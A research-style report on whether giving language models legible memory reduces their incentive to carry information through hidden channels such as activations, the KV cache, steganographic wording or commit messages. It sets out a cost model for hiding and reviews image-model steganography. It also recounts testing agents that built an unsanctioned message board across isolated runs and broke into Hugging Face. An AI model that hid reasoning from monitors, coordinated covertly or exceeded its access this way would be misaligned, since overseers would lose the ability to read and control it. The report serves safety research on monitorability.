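# Does giving AI models readable memory reduce the pressure to hide information?

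## What are readable memory and hidden state channels?

A large language model is a program that continues text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models, and so do "agents", which use tools over hundreds of steps to carry out long jobs like rewriting a company's software. During a long job, the model has to carry information from one step to the next, sometimes from one day to the next, but on its own it has nowhere lasting to keep it. Developers therefore give models places to write, such as a space for reasoning before the answer or a file of notes. People can read what the model writes there, and so can a monitor, which is a person or a second model that reads the first model's text to detect misbehaviour.

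Safety researchers put a good deal of hope in this kind of reading. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a paper with authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta among others, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) described reading models' reasoning as a new and fragile opportunity. But a model can also carry information in ways a reader would miss. Giving it a good readable place to write may remove its reasons for doing that, or may only give it more room while it keeps using the hidden ways too.

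In this report, *state* means information that a model needs later in the same task or in a future one, and must carry forward somehow.

### How a model produces text, and what it keeps

Models process text as tokens, which are often words or parts of words. *KV Cache Compression Through the Lens of Transform Coding* (Laus, Verdun and colleagues, 2026) explains that the model predicts the next token from the sequence so far, appends it and repeats. Nearly all current models are transformers, which turn each token into a list of numbers and pass these lists through a stack of layers. Within a layer, the tokens exchange information through attention. Every token gets a query (roughly, the kind of information relevant to it), a key (the kind of information it can provide) and a value (the content it contributes). The model compares the newest token's query with all the keys so far, converts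 the similarity scores into weights that add up to one, and takes the weighted average of the values. If a story reaches the word "she", the query at that point may match the key of a name several pages back, and the value stored there helps the model identify who "she" is.

Recomputing all those keys and values for every new token would waste a lot of computation, so the software stores them in the KV cache, which grows with the text. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) treats the cache as the model's running state, meaning that the model needs only the cache and the newest token to take its next step. But the cache is still a by-product of the text, because running the same model on the same tokens will, for practical purposes, rebuild the same cache.

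The context window is all the text a model can refer to while generating a response, including the response itself. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, compares it to working memory in *Context windows*. The window has a fixed limit, which exceeds a million tokens in the largest models. The model's reasoning can count towards that limit, along with the input and the answer.

Nothing in the window outlasts the request unless some software stores it and supplies it again. OpenAI's guide *Conversation state* describes each request as "independent and stateless". In its example, a knock-knock joke, the developer has to send the earlier lines along with the new one. A chat feels continuous because the application does this every time. OpenAI can also keep the history on its own servers, so that the developer sends only an identifier, but it still charges for all the earlier tokens as input,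 which shows that the model receives them again with each request. The model's weights, the billions of numbers set in training, don't change during ordinary use, so yesterday's conversation leaves no trace in them either.

### Places to write that people can read

*Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) sorts AI agents' memory into text, weights, and "latent" memory, meaning the model's internal numbers. It also separates memory that serves a single task from memory that lasts across tasks. Readable memory belongs to the text group and can be of either duration.

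The shortest-lived kind of readable memory is the chain of thought, the text a model writes while reasoning, before its answer. A model asked how many minutes there are between 10:47 and 13:05 might write that it is 13 minutes to 11:00, then two hours, then five more minutes, and answer 138. The 13 is a piece of state that the model works out, writes down, and reads back from its own text a line later.

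A scratchpad is a space the developer sets aside for an agent's working notes during a task. Some writers use the word for the chain of thought, but an agent can go back and revise a scratchpad, unlike its chain of thought. An agent comparing the prices of forty suppliers might keep the cheapest offer so far at the top of its scratchpad, above a list of the suppliers it has ruled out.

Notes files persist between sessions. Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, starts each session with an empty context window, but the model keeps notes for itself in plain text files, with an index named MEMORY.md. The software loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of that index, whichever is less, at the start of every conversation. If a user asks Claude to remember to install packages with one program and not another, the user can later find that preference in these files and edit or delete it.

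Another form of readable memory is the summary of a long session. When a conversation approaches the limit of its context window, the developer can replace the older part with a shorter text, which companies call compaction. In Anthropic's *Compaction overview*, Claude writes this replacement as a summary. The default instructions in Anthropic's *Compaction* are to write down anything helpful, "including the state, next steps, learnings", and automatic compaction starts at 150,000 tokens unless the developer sets another figure. After a long day of building a website, the summary might list which pages work, which bug remains and what the model has already tried. The model can no longer see what the summary leaves out, unless the model or the developer saved it elsewhere.

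A retrievable memory store holds more than the context window, and the model fetches only what it needs. In an example from Anthropic's *Memory tool*, a user asks for help with a customer service ticket. Claude lists the files in its memory directory, opens one containing customer service guidelines and uses it in the reply. The tool also adds a standing instruction to the prompt, warning the model that its context "might be reset at any moment" and that it may lose anything it has not written down. Researchers have built many similar stores, and *Memory in the LLM Era* (2026) compares several of them, including MemoryBank, A-MEM, Mem0 and MemGPT.

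*Legible memory* is stored text that a person or another model can read and correctly understand. A note reading "R4 as before, skip B" is text, but it isn't legible because a stranger would understand almost none of it.

### Where state can hide

A hidden state channel is any route by which a model carries forward usable information that a reader of its text would miss. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (2026) defines hidden content through the gap between an observer who can decode a message and one who cannot. If the first can do something with the text that the second can't, the text contains hidden information, and an investigator can look for it by comparing how the two act.

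The most obvious place for a model to hide information is its internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing a token. A model can do a lot of work in them. If it answers an addition problem with "138" and no written steps, it has still done the addition. *Hidden Reasoning in LLMs*, a taxonomy of the subject, uses the term "hidden parallelized reasoning" for important steps that take place in activations and never appear in the chain of thought. However, most activations are lost once an ordinary transformer has chosen its token. Later steps can use only that token and the stored keys and values.

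That makes the KV cache the second place to look. Suppose a model reads a long contract and, at the end of clause 9, detects a conflict with clause 2. The keys and values at that position may hold this result, so the model could use it pages later even though no sentence mentions it. In *Memory for Large Language Models*, Zhoubian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) class the cache as implicit memory, because it is a by-product of computation and has no separate interface for reading or writing, and as short-term memory, because it lasts only as long as the context window or session. Experiments are needed to determine how much information a real cache holds beyond what the text says.

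State can also be hidden in the wording of ordinary text. A writer's choices, for instance between synonyms or ways to open a sentence, can carry a message. Artem Karpov, who writes about hidden reasoning in language models, reproduces an example in which a model had to track whether an imaginary agent faced north or south while writing a short essay on the Fermi paradox (the puzzle of why humanity has seen no sign of aliens). The model recorded the direction by starting sentences with N or S. GPT-4.5 did only about as well with this scheme as with no reasoning at all. Unlike the KV cache, though, the wording lasts as long as the text does, so it can pass through a notes file into the next session.

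The remaining place to store information is the world outside the model. Hu and colleagues list editing a software repository and modifying a shared memory buffer among the things agents do, and these changes leave traces that the same agent or another can read later. Karpov raises the possibility that a programming agent could slip secrets into commit messages, the short descriptions that accompany changes to code. Even if such a message were in plain English, a monitor that reads the chain of thought and the notes file but never opens the repository would miss it.

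An outsider often can't tell which of these places a model is using. If incriminating reasoning disappears from a chain of thought while the behaviour continues, the reasoning may have moved into the activations or the model may have encoded it in the text, as *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision* points out.

### Permission, readability and disguise

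A *sanctioned channel* is a place that the developer has provided and permits an AI model to use for writing or sending information. A channel can be sanctioned whether or not anyone can read its contents.

The plain-English commit message shows that a channel can be readable without being permitted. Anthropic defines permitted memory by location, instructing developers who use its memory tool to confine every memory operation to a single directory and reject any path outside it. This rule blocks files outside the directory, but it doesn't stop a model from hiding information in odd word choices inside a permitted file.

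A developer can approve a memory channel that its customers cannot read. OpenAI also offers compaction, but its version returns an encrypted item that carries forward "key prior state and reasoning" and that OpenAI calls "opaque and not intended to be human-interpretable". This channel is sanctioned, but it is not legible memory, because a customer who wants to monitor an agent cannot read it. OpenAI's interface also returns the model's reasoning in encrypted form by default.

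Illegible text comes in two kinds, which call for different defences. A monitor can't read a cipher, but it can detect that the text is scrambled and raise an alarm. Steganography hides information inside text or images that look ordinary, so the monitor has no obvious sign to detect. *Encoded reasoning* covers both, as long as the reader can't follow the reasoning. *NEST*, a study of 34 models, uses "steganographic" only for secret reasoning within innocuous text.

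Not everyone uses the term this way. Skaf and colleagues used "steganography" for an experiment in which models learned to write letters such as "R" and "L", apparently for right and left. Karpov objects that this is ciphered reasoning, where "the act of hiding information is not itself hidden", and notes that one could ask the model what the letters mean. The objection seems right, and it matters in practice because counting strange-looking passages will find ciphers but miss steganography altogether. The classical method for detecting steganography compares a suspect text with a known distribution of innocent ones, and nobody has such a distribution for the reasoning of language models.

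### What "pressure" means

Much of a modern model's behaviour comes from reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the choices in high-scoring attempts more likely. The grader may be a program that runs tests on the model's code, a person, or another model. In the simplest version, each attempt gets a single score, so the algorithm reinforces everything the model did in a high-scoring attempt, including habits that didn't help. Over thousands of attempts, the irrelevant habits tend to cancel out, and the ones that raised the score remain.

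Training makes a behaviour more frequent when it earns more reward, so there is pressure to hide information when a model gets more reward for carrying state by a hidden route than for carrying it in the open. Suppose a model sometimes takes notes in full sentences and sometimes in clipped abbreviations. If the abbreviations leave more of the context window free for work, those attempts will score a little higher and the abbreviations will spread, even though the developer never asked for them and the model isn't trying to confuse anyone. After enough training, the notes may be unreadable. A model could also learn to hide things from its monitor on purpose, but the phrase "pressure to hide" does not assume that it has. *Grading*, which means letting the content of a text affect the reward a model gets in training, can create this pressure.

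### The two views

A task that requires a model to carry state can be run under two conditions that differ only in whether the model has readable memory. Without that memory, some of the state the model later uses will pass through hidden channels.

The *substitution view* holds that models use hidden channels less once readable memory is available, because they use the memory instead. The view is wrong if hidden use stays level or rises. The intuition is that models learned from human writing, so they can write plain notes easily, while a private code takes effort and garbles information.

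According to the *added-capacity view*, readable memory lets a model carry more information in total without reducing the amount it carries in hidden channels. This view is wrong if the model uses hidden channels less once it has the memory, or if it ignores the memory and so gains no capacity. In the view's favour, a notes file does not switch off the activations or the KV cache, and it does not change a model's incentive to hide a particular fact from its monitor.

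If hidden-channel use fell by half, that would support substitution, though the remaining half would still concern a safety team. If the model wasn't already using a hidden channel, the comparison can't test either view. Full, sensible notes don't show which view is right, because we would expect them under either one, so researchers also have to measure hidden-channel use. The answer may also depend on the kind of state. Substitution could hold for the running total in a long calculation but fail for a fact that would lower the model's reward if the monitor read it.

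## Why would training ever favour a hidden channel?

A model that can write "the total so far is 412" has no obvious use for a secret code meaning the same thing. Anyone who thinks training could still produce such a code has to explain why it would get more reward than the plain sentence. Researchers were arguing about this in 2022, before companies trained models to reason at length, and their arguments are directly relevant to readable memory.

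### Reward for results alone

A Ray (2022) argued in the LessWrong post *Steganography in Chain of Thought Reasoning* that two conditions are enough for training to favour a hidden channel. One is that a model can choose between phrasings that mean nearly the same thing, such as "I'm hungry" and "I could use a snack". The other is that training rewards the final result and ignores how the model's text reached it.

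Ray imagined a model that sees a useful hint at the first step of a task and loses access to it afterwards. The developer samples many chains of thought, keeps the successful ones and trains the model on them. Suppose the hint is that the answer to a question is "yes", and by chance the model opens with "Let's see" slightly more often when it has seen that hint. If a later step also happens to be more likely to answer "yes" after "Let's see", the two tendencies together make success more likely, and training strengthens both. After enough rounds, the opening words convey the answer to the later step, while a reader notices at most a slightly repetitive style. Ray stressed that none of this requires deception.

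During reinforcement learning, developers often penalise the model for straying from the text it would have written before that training began, using a measure called KL divergence. Ray expected this penalty to push hidden information into the places where the original model was undecided, and the arithmetic supports that. Picking one of two equally likely phrasings adds one bit of divergence, whereas picking a phrase that had a one in a thousand chance adds about ten. A commenter objected that every choice of phrasing incurs some penalty, and thought a model would find it easier to change the ideas in its text than the grammar, since language models have much firmer expectations about grammar. A reader could see changes to the ideas. Ray thought that experiments would answer this better than argument.

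Another commenter, Vaniver, asked why a model that has a relevant fact wouldn't just write it down and carry on: "I don't see how steganography is rewarded over openness." This is the intuition behind the substitution view, and it is the right challenge, because training would favour a hidden channel only if it did better than the open one. Ray replied that training can penalise openness. If the useful information is an idea that has no ordinary words yet, spelling it out means writing text to which the original model would have given a very low probability, and the KL penalty discourages such text.

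Vaniver did expect hidden content in one case, a memory task in which a model reads a passage, takes notes, and then answers questions from the notes alone. Vaniver thought the model would probably pack extra information into the wording of the notes. A plausible reason is that the notes are shorter than the passage and the model doesn't know which details the questions will cover.

### Four sources of pressure

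Researchers have since listed more pressures that might push reasoning out of sight. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) names six: drift, pressure from monitors, pressure on length, spillover from training on final answers, growing capability, and a deliberate choice by the model. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) adds rewards that don't capture what the developer wanted. To judge what readable memory can do, it helps to sort these pressures into four groups by what would relieve them: the model has no permitted place for the state it needs, the place is too small or takes too many resources to use, the developer penalises the text's content, or nothing rewards readability and the text drifts.

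The simplest reason training may favour a hidden channel is that the model has no readable place to put information it needs. In a transformer, information can't flow from later layers back to earlier ones except through the text, so any long enough series of dependent steps has to pass through the chain of thought, which Korbak and colleagues describe as the model's working memory. If the developer demands an immediate answer, the model must either fit the steps into its activations or do without them. The same thing can happen between sessions. A programming agent might learn on Monday that a server rejects files over 10 megabytes, then start Tuesday with an empty context. Without a notes file, it can only rediscover the limit or rely on some trace of it left in the code.

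Giving a model a readable place to store its state doesn't help much if the state doesn't fit there. A few months before Ray's post, Hoagy (2022), in *Note-Taking without Hidden Messages*, proposed making an agent's plans readable by requiring it to turn its internal state into human language while planning, and then back again. But Hoagy saw "a strong incentive to hide additional information" in the notes. Such an agent's state is a long list of numbers, many of which have no everyday name, and the design also penalised long notes. The readable channel itself created the pressure, because it was compulsory and narrow.

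Hoagy later suggested a remedy in the comments under Ray's post. The developer could give the model some non-linguistic bits alongside the text and leave them free of training pressure, in the hope that this "soaks up" whatever words express badly. This is an early version of the substitution view. But the extra channel would not be legible, so people would have to study it with interpretability tools, which are methods for working out what a network's internal numbers represent.

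A penalty on length can have the same effect as a lack of room. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* notes that reinforcement learning tends to lengthen chains of thought, which raises the cost of running a model. Many developers respond by penalising length during training. According to *Open Weight Training Practices and Implications for CoT*, a review of published training methods, Moonshot AI penalised length so harshly in training Kimi K2 that the model's reasoning came to one paragraph at most. Long reasoning can be a disadvantage even without a penalty. In the experiments on optimal length, accuracy in mathematics and programming peaked at an intermediate length and then fell.

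It doesn't follow that a model under a length charge will start hiding things. Luc Feron and a co-author tested this on small open models for *Side Effects of Length Penalty in RL* (2026). They trained the models on mathematics problems with the reward

R = accuracy × (1 − α·σ(z)),

where z compares the length of an attempt with other correct attempts at the same problem, σ turns it into a number between 0 and 1, and α sets the strength of the charge. A wrong answer earned nothing, and among right answers the shorter ones earned more. The researchers then asked multiple-choice questions with a planted hint, such as a Stanford professor's opinion, and looked at the cases where the hint changed the model's answer. The more training had shortened the reasoning, the more often the model openly said it was relying on the hint. They couldn't fully explain why. An earlier paper had found the opposite,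 but it had searched for words like "Stanford" and had not asked whether the model said that its answer depended on the hint.

With shortened reasoning, one model's accuracy at counting the spelling mistakes in a long text containing a single error fell from 94% to 84%. In half of the failures, it had saved tokens by checking paragraph by paragraph instead of word by word, as it had before. The hint test can't determine whether some of the mathematics moved into the activations, but the study does show that a penalty per token can lead a model to work less thoroughly.

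More room doesn't relieve a penalty on content, because the penalty depends on what the text says. *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision* mentions customer preferences and regulation as reasons to apply one, and developers also don't want a product to produce visible reasoning about committing fraud. The review of training methods found two developers that had openly said they trained reasoning against a reward model, a model that scores text. DeepSeek did so for harmlessness in DeepSeek-R1, and MiniMax did so heavily in MiniMax-M1. The known danger is that a model stops writing about misbehaviour but continues to misbehave, as happened in OpenAI's experiments for *CoT Monitoring*.

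How the model adapts probably depends on the penalty. The *Roadmap* suggests that using a monitor to penalise certain topics might lead to new vocabulary for those topics, and that also penalising anything incomprehensible might lead to steganography. Developers can also penalise reasoning by accident. The same weights usually produce both the reasoning and the answer, so penalising a word in answers can make it rarer in the reasoning. And if a developer changes its training whenever a monitor catches misbehaviour, the misbehaviour that survives will tend to be the kind the monitor misses, even though no training run penalised the text itself.

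The remaining explanation is drift. Korbak and colleagues point out that before reasoning models, nearly all training pressure came from text that people had written or judged. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks the answer, and often nothing checks whether a person could follow the reasoning. The *Roadmap* compares the result to the way isolated human populations come to speak differently, and reports that OpenAI's o3 used unusual terms in non-standard ways that amounted to its own dialect. It also describes two restraints on drift. The KL penalty keeps the model close to its earlier style, though it may still let meanings change while the text looks conventional. The model must also still write answers people can understand, which makes maintaining a second language a burden. Some developers add a third restraint by rewarding readability directly, as DeepSeek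 did with a reward for keeping to one language.

The evidence on drift is mixed. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) found that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards can make reasoning easier to monitor, although training with longer contexts may reduce this gain even as it improves performance. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) quotes Google DeepMind describing Gemini 4 Argon's reasoning as "legible, informative, and free of spontaneous obfuscation", even though the company found this model harder to monitor than earlier ones. So a large amount of reinforcement learning doesn't always make reasoning unreadable. But where drift does occur, a notes file doesn't prevent it, because the language in the notes can drift too.

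### A small cost model

A toy calculation, created for this report with invented numbers, helps show how these pressures combine.

Take one item of state, with a size of b bits, that adds v to the model's reward if it is still available later. The model has three options:

- Writing it openly nets v − c_L·b − g, where c_L is the cost per bit of legible text and g is the penalty on its content.
- Hiding it nets v − c_H·b − r, where c_H is the cost per bit of hiding and r is the expected cost of discovery, meaning the punishment multiplied by the chance that a monitor notices.
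- Omitting it nets 0.

Training favours the option with the highest result. Without legible memory, the open option isn't there.

If v = 10, b = 4, c_L = 0.5, c_H = 1.5 and r = 1, hiding the item nets 10 − 6 − 1 = 3, which is better than omitting it.

| Situation | Write openly | Hide | Omit | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No legible memory | not available | 3 | 0 | Hide |
| Cheap legible memory, no penalty (c_L = 0.5, g = 0) | 8 | 3 | 0 | Write openly |
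| Cheap legible memory, content penalty (c_L = 0.5, g = 9) | −1 | 3 | 0 | Hide |
| Expensive legible memory, no penalty (c_L = 2, g = 0) | 2 | 3 | 0 | Hide |

Models stop hiding information altogether when readable memory is unpenalised and little else discourages its use. Hiding returns when the penalty or another disincentive is large enough, even though the memory is still available and readable.

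In general, hiding an item scores higher than writing it openly when c_L·b + g is greater than c_H·b + r. The item's value, v, is the same either way, so it affects only whether the model keeps the item at all. With the penalty at 9, hiding yields v − 7, so the model would drop an item worth 6 and hide an item worth 10. A developer who penalises some content and sees it disappear may therefore have removed only the less valuable items and led the model to hide the rest.

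By the same inequality, a model with low-cost memory starts hiding information once the penalty exceeds 5. With no penalty, it starts once legible text costs more than 1.75 per bit.

The added-capacity view is strongest if the memory itself makes hiding easier, because more stored text means more word choices in which to put a message. Suppose this lowers c_H to 1, so that hiding nets 5. Openness still nets more, at 8, when there is no penalty, but the model now starts hiding at a penalty of 3, or 1.25 per bit. If a developer adds a large notes file and keeps a moderate penalty of 4 on its content, the model would have stayed open at the old c_H but hides at the new one.

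Legible memory removes the pressure to hide information when the model had nowhere else to write it. When the pressure comes from limited space or a penalty for using space, legible memory relieves it only if the memory is large enough and the penalty for using it is low enough. If a notes file has space for two items out of five, the model has the same choice as before for the other three, and hiding at 3 still beats omission. Legible memory does not reduce a penalty on content, since g stays the same however much space there is.

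It also doesn't stop drift. Suppose the model can write a private shorthand in the notes file at 0.4 per bit, and nobody checks whether the notes make sense, so r = 0. The shorthand nets 8.4, compared with 8 for plain English. The model gains only slightly, but a reader can no longer understand the notes. In this example, any penalty above 0.4 for unreadable notes would make plain English the better choice again.

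### Would training find the hidden option?

The calculation treats each item separately and makes the model choose one option, but a model could write the main point openly and hide a detail. It also uses a single value of c_H, although hidden channels differ a great deal. For the KV cache, c_H may be close to zero. At 0.1 per bit with no risk of discovery, the cache would net 9.6 and beat even legible memory that is easy to use. On those numbers, readable memory would mainly displace hidden channels for state that has to outlast the session, since the cache is gone by then.

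How hard it is to hide information, c_H, also varies between models. Davies and Bearman report that, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it disclosed "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" and said that the range of tasks the model could do without any chain of thought had "greatly expanded". This suggests that c_H has fallen for work inside the activations. A notes file that was easy enough to use for training to favour it in an older model might therefore not be favoured in a newer one.

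The formula's largest omission is whether the model would discover the hidden option during training. The formula picks the best option from a list, but reinforcement learning can only strengthen things the model already does from time to time. A code in word choice needs a habit of writing it and a matching habit of reading it. Either habit alone earns no reward, so a hidden option worth 3 could go unused throughout training. In Ray's story, both habits arise by chance. How often that happens in practice depends on how hard hidden reasoning is to learn.

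Training can find shorthand much more easily than steganography, because each word the model leaves out immediately saves a token. Compression and drift therefore look like more likely products of ordinary training. The *Roadmap* expects the same even of a model that hides its reasoning on purpose, since odd language is simpler to produce than a code that also has to read naturally. Its 2025 survey of the evidence found that models had not shown significant encoded reasoning unless instructed or trained to.

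When a developer adds a notes file also matters, for the same reason. If the file is there during training, the model can easily discover plain writing, and the higher reward for it can displace a habit of using a hidden channel. If the developer adds the file after training, no further reward can change the model's habits, so its use of the file will depend on what it has already learned.

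## Do systems build their own channel when none is provided?

In 2017 researchers discovered that an image program had learned to write and read a hidden code, although nobody had asked it to. One might expect training to find such codes rarely, because a code is useful only once a system can both write and read it.

### Photographs hidden in maps

A CycleGAN is a program that learns to translate between two kinds of picture, such as aerial photographs and street maps, without needing matched pairs. Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, trained one on about 1,000 photographs and about 1,000 maps. One neural network, F, turns a photograph x into a map, and another, G, turns a map y into a photograph. Two more networks, called discriminators, learn to tell generated pictures from real ones, and training rewards F and G for producing pictures that the discriminators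 classify as real.

On its own, that would let F produce plausible maps of the wrong places. CycleGAN therefore also penalises a round-trip loss,

‖G(F(x)) − x‖ + ‖F(G(y)) − y‖,

which is the difference between a picture and the same picture after translation there and back. The hope was that F would draw the right streets and buildings, because G would need them to rebuild the photograph.

But a map leaves out most of what a photograph shows. Suppose a map shows ten buildings as plain grey blocks, and each real roof could have any of twenty appearances. About ten trillion photographs then share that one map, and G needs about 43 extra bits to pick the right one. F can't draw the roofs, because real maps don't show them and the discriminator would penalise the result. It could instead encode the missing information by changing the brightness of 44 pixels by an amount too small to see.

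Chu and colleagues noticed this in a photograph of a white roof with a pattern of black dots. The map showed the roof as solid grey, yet G reproduced the dots precisely. When they boosted the map's local contrast, areas that had looked blank were full of fine variation.

They then added random noise to the maps. Imperceptible noise, with a typical strength of three brightness levels out of 256, changed the rebuilt photograph nearly as much as any stronger noise did. Saving the map as a JPEG, which discards fine detail, also destroyed the reconstruction. Smoother noise, in which neighbouring pixels change together, did much less harm. G was evidently getting most of its information from faint pixel-to-pixel variation rather than from the visible streets and buildings.

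This code was unusually easy to find through training. The algorithm adjusts F and G together, and it can calculate how each change to the map would affect the rebuilt photograph because pixels can change by any tiny amount. As training went on, smaller changes to a map were enough to make G produce a chosen photograph, so the network that read the code was adapting to the one that wrote it. A language model that gets one score per attempt has far less guidance and must choose whole tokens. CycleGAN is good evidence that an unmet need for state can create a hidden channel, but it doesn't show how often this would happen in text.

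Chu and colleagues also proposed adding a fourth channel to the map, besides red, green and blue. F could then store the missing detail there and would no longer need to hide it in the picture. This is the substitution view applied to images, although a person might not understand the fourth channel. They left testing the idea to later work.

### Blocking the hidden route or opening a permitted one

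Several later groups tried to disrupt the hidden code instead. Utz, Weise and colleagues (2023) compared three ways of doing this in *Focus on Content not Noise*. They used CycleGAN to turn masks marking cell nuclei into artificial microscope images for training other software. In one case, the artificial image showed a single nucleus, but the second network, which turns images back into masks, still rebuilt almost the whole original mask, including the other nuclei.

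Each remedy altered the image before the second network received it. One added random noise, another passed the image through a denoising network, and the third, proposed by Utz and colleagues, filtered out the finest half of the detail. Judging by eye, they saw no hidden information after filtering. They thought that noise had also removed it but made textures less realistic and results erratic, and that the denoising network had only reduced it. On the more varied of two datasets, 94.0% of the nuclei detected by software trained on the filtered images were correct, compared with 74.3% for ordinary CycleGAN. The simpler dataset had less hiding to begin with, as one would expect if the amount of hiding depends on how much information an image has to carry.

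But filtering did not make the first network draw the missing nuclei. Its images still differed from the original masks, and the rebuilt masks now differed from them in the same way. Once CycleGAN could no longer hide the information, it lost it instead of writing it openly, which in the cost model is a move from hiding to omission.

*High-Fidelity and Arbitrary Face Editing* (Gao, Wei and colleagues, 2021) came closer to testing substitution because it gave the detail a permitted route. The paper studied programs that edit photographs of faces and are also trained to reverse their edits and recover the original. When an existing program, StarGAN, added glasses to a face, the wrinkles and moles disappeared, but nearly all of them came back when it removed the glasses.

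Attempts to stop the program from hiding detail worked badly. One method trained it to return the original photograph whenever the user asked for no change, which leaves no room for a hidden version of the detail. Programs trained this way tended to leave the photograph unchanged even when the user asked for an edit. Another method flipped, recoloured or rotated the pictures between the two steps, but this did not stop the hiding.

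Their own program, HifaFace, copies fine detail, such as edges and skin texture, from the input photograph straight to the later stages of the network, so the detail can reach the output without passing through the network's narrow middle. HifaFace also has a second discriminator, which penalises pictures that lack realistic fine detail.

Gao and colleagues scored each version by its self-reconstruction error. They ran it twice in a row, requesting no change each time, and measured the difference between the first result and the second. If wrinkles vanish from the first picture and return in the second, the first must have contained them in a form that a viewer couldn't see.

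| Version | Direct path carries | Second discriminator | Self-reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full HifaFace | Fine detail | Yes | 0.021 |
| No direct path | Nothing | Yes | 0.049 |
| Coarse path | Overall appearance only | Yes | 0.060 |
| Ordinary path | Unfiltered features | Yes | 0.068 |
| No second discriminator | Fine detail | No | 0.057 |

With the second discriminator in place, adding the fine-detail path cut the error by 57%, from 0.049 to 0.021, which favours substitution. But the path reduced the error much less without a reward for visible detail, and a path for the wrong sort of information didn't help at all. The high error for the ordinary path is harder to explain, since a path that carried both fine and coarse detail through HifaFace's own filters did nearly as well as the full program. Gao and colleagues report no version that lacks both the path and the second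 discriminator, so the effect of the path by itself is unknown.

A bigger problem is that the error doesn't measure only hiding. Adding noise gave a score of 0.122, far worse than any version in the table, even though Gao and colleagues thought the noise had somewhat reduced the hiding. An older program, RelGAN, scored 0.024, almost as well as HifaFace, although they found its pictures visibly lost detail. A program would also score badly if its second copy just came out worse than its first.

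The direct path makes open writing easier, which corresponds to lowering c_L in the cost model. It is not a memory, because it operates within a single edit and the next edit still receives only the picture. Chu and colleagues' fourth channel would be closer to a notes file, because it would travel with the map and G could read it later.

### State carried in a model's own output

CycleGAN could hide a photograph in a map only because the map came back as input. Language models often get their own output back as input too. For example, a programmer might have an assistant write a function on Monday, then paste it into a new session on Friday to have it changed. The model then receives text from an earlier session even though nobody has given it a memory.

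*Position* (Salem, Paverd and Abdelnabi, 2026) defines *implicit memory* as a model's ability to encode information in its output and recover it when that output returns as input, possibly through a different user. This only requires that the model eventually receives its own earlier text, which is increasingly likely. The paper cites an audit that found AI-generated material in 74.2% of 900,000 new web pages from April 2025. Emails, support tickets and documents in a search index can also return to the model.

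A model can reliably add to implicit memory but can't reliably delete from it. If an item is missing from a returned document, the model can't tell whether an earlier session removed it or the user pasted in a copy from before it was added. Implicit memory would therefore suit a growing list of things tried better than a plan that keeps changing.

Salem and colleagues distinguish two forms of implicit memory. One is *induced* implicit memory, which somebody creates deliberately through instructions or training. They induced it themselves, and the results depended heavily on the model. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 carried forward and updated an eight-item hidden record without a mistake in 81.1% of cases when it reasoned at length, but in only 31.2% with reasoning switched off. Stripping out invisible characters or having another model paraphrase the text removed the simplest version of the code, though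 they expect codes based on meaning to be harder to remove.

*Organic* implicit memory would appear without anyone asking for it. Salem and colleagues think that "when no explicit memory module is available", it could help a model that repeatedly revises its own work to respect earlier constraints and avoid working things out again. They explicitly do not claim that this happens in today's models.

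That condition implies that an explicit memory would substitute for a hidden one, because it would remove the reason they give for the hidden one. They didn't test this. Their experiments show that models can carry hidden state when instructed to, and that reasoning models are much better at it. These results help show how difficult hiding is, but not whether ordinary training would ever lead to it. Their argument also doesn't cover information that a model has some reason to keep from its readers, since a visible memory wouldn't help the model hide it.

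### The message board at OpenAI

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. They had organised themselves on a message board they built. Nobody had told them to build it, and it carried information between runs that OpenAI meant to keep apart, so it resembles organic implicit memory in some ways. But the agents wrote most of their messages to be understood, rather than hiding them inside text that served another purpose.

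Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) give the fullest account of the board in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, a safety organisation. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' chains of thought. They had to use other AI agents to read most of this material, and sometimes caught those agents' errors late, so their counts are estimates.

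Agents had started leaving notes for each other two months earlier. On 12 May, an agent in training needed a protein database file it couldn't reach. It reasoned that an agent in another environment might have the file, so it uploaded a note to Artifactory, the internal package store from which OpenAI's agents install software. In the note, it named the file and asked anyone who found it to upload it. By the next day, other agents were finding similar notes. OpenAI explains in its technical report that the agents could read and write these notes without a security flaw because they all used the same login to the store.

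An outage led OpenAI to rebuild the store in early July, and the rebuild erased the notes as a side effect. By 8 July the agents had replaced the lost board with a more awkward one, putting their messages in folder names instead of in files.

An agent that called itself PHASEONE10841 started the main board. It was working on ExploitGym, a test in which each task gives an agent software with a known flaw and asks it to use that flaw to obtain a secret string, the flag. PHASEONE10841 had concluded that the flaw it was given could never reveal the flag, and it had noticed other agents using the store at the same time, so it posted a request for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

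Impossible tasks played a large part in this. ExploitGym estimates that 30–40% of its targets can't be exploited through the intended flaw. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. The agents also had unusually large budgets, so they could keep looking for a way out long after an ordinary run would have ended.

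In the first hours, most messages were about solving the tasks as set. Agents asked each other technical questions, and some with identical tasks formed teams. OpenAI hadn't permitted them to collaborate, but the messages were otherwise what one might want from colleagues. PHASEONE10841 later gave its notes to a newcomer with the same task and far more budget left, and the newcomer used them to avoid repeating work.

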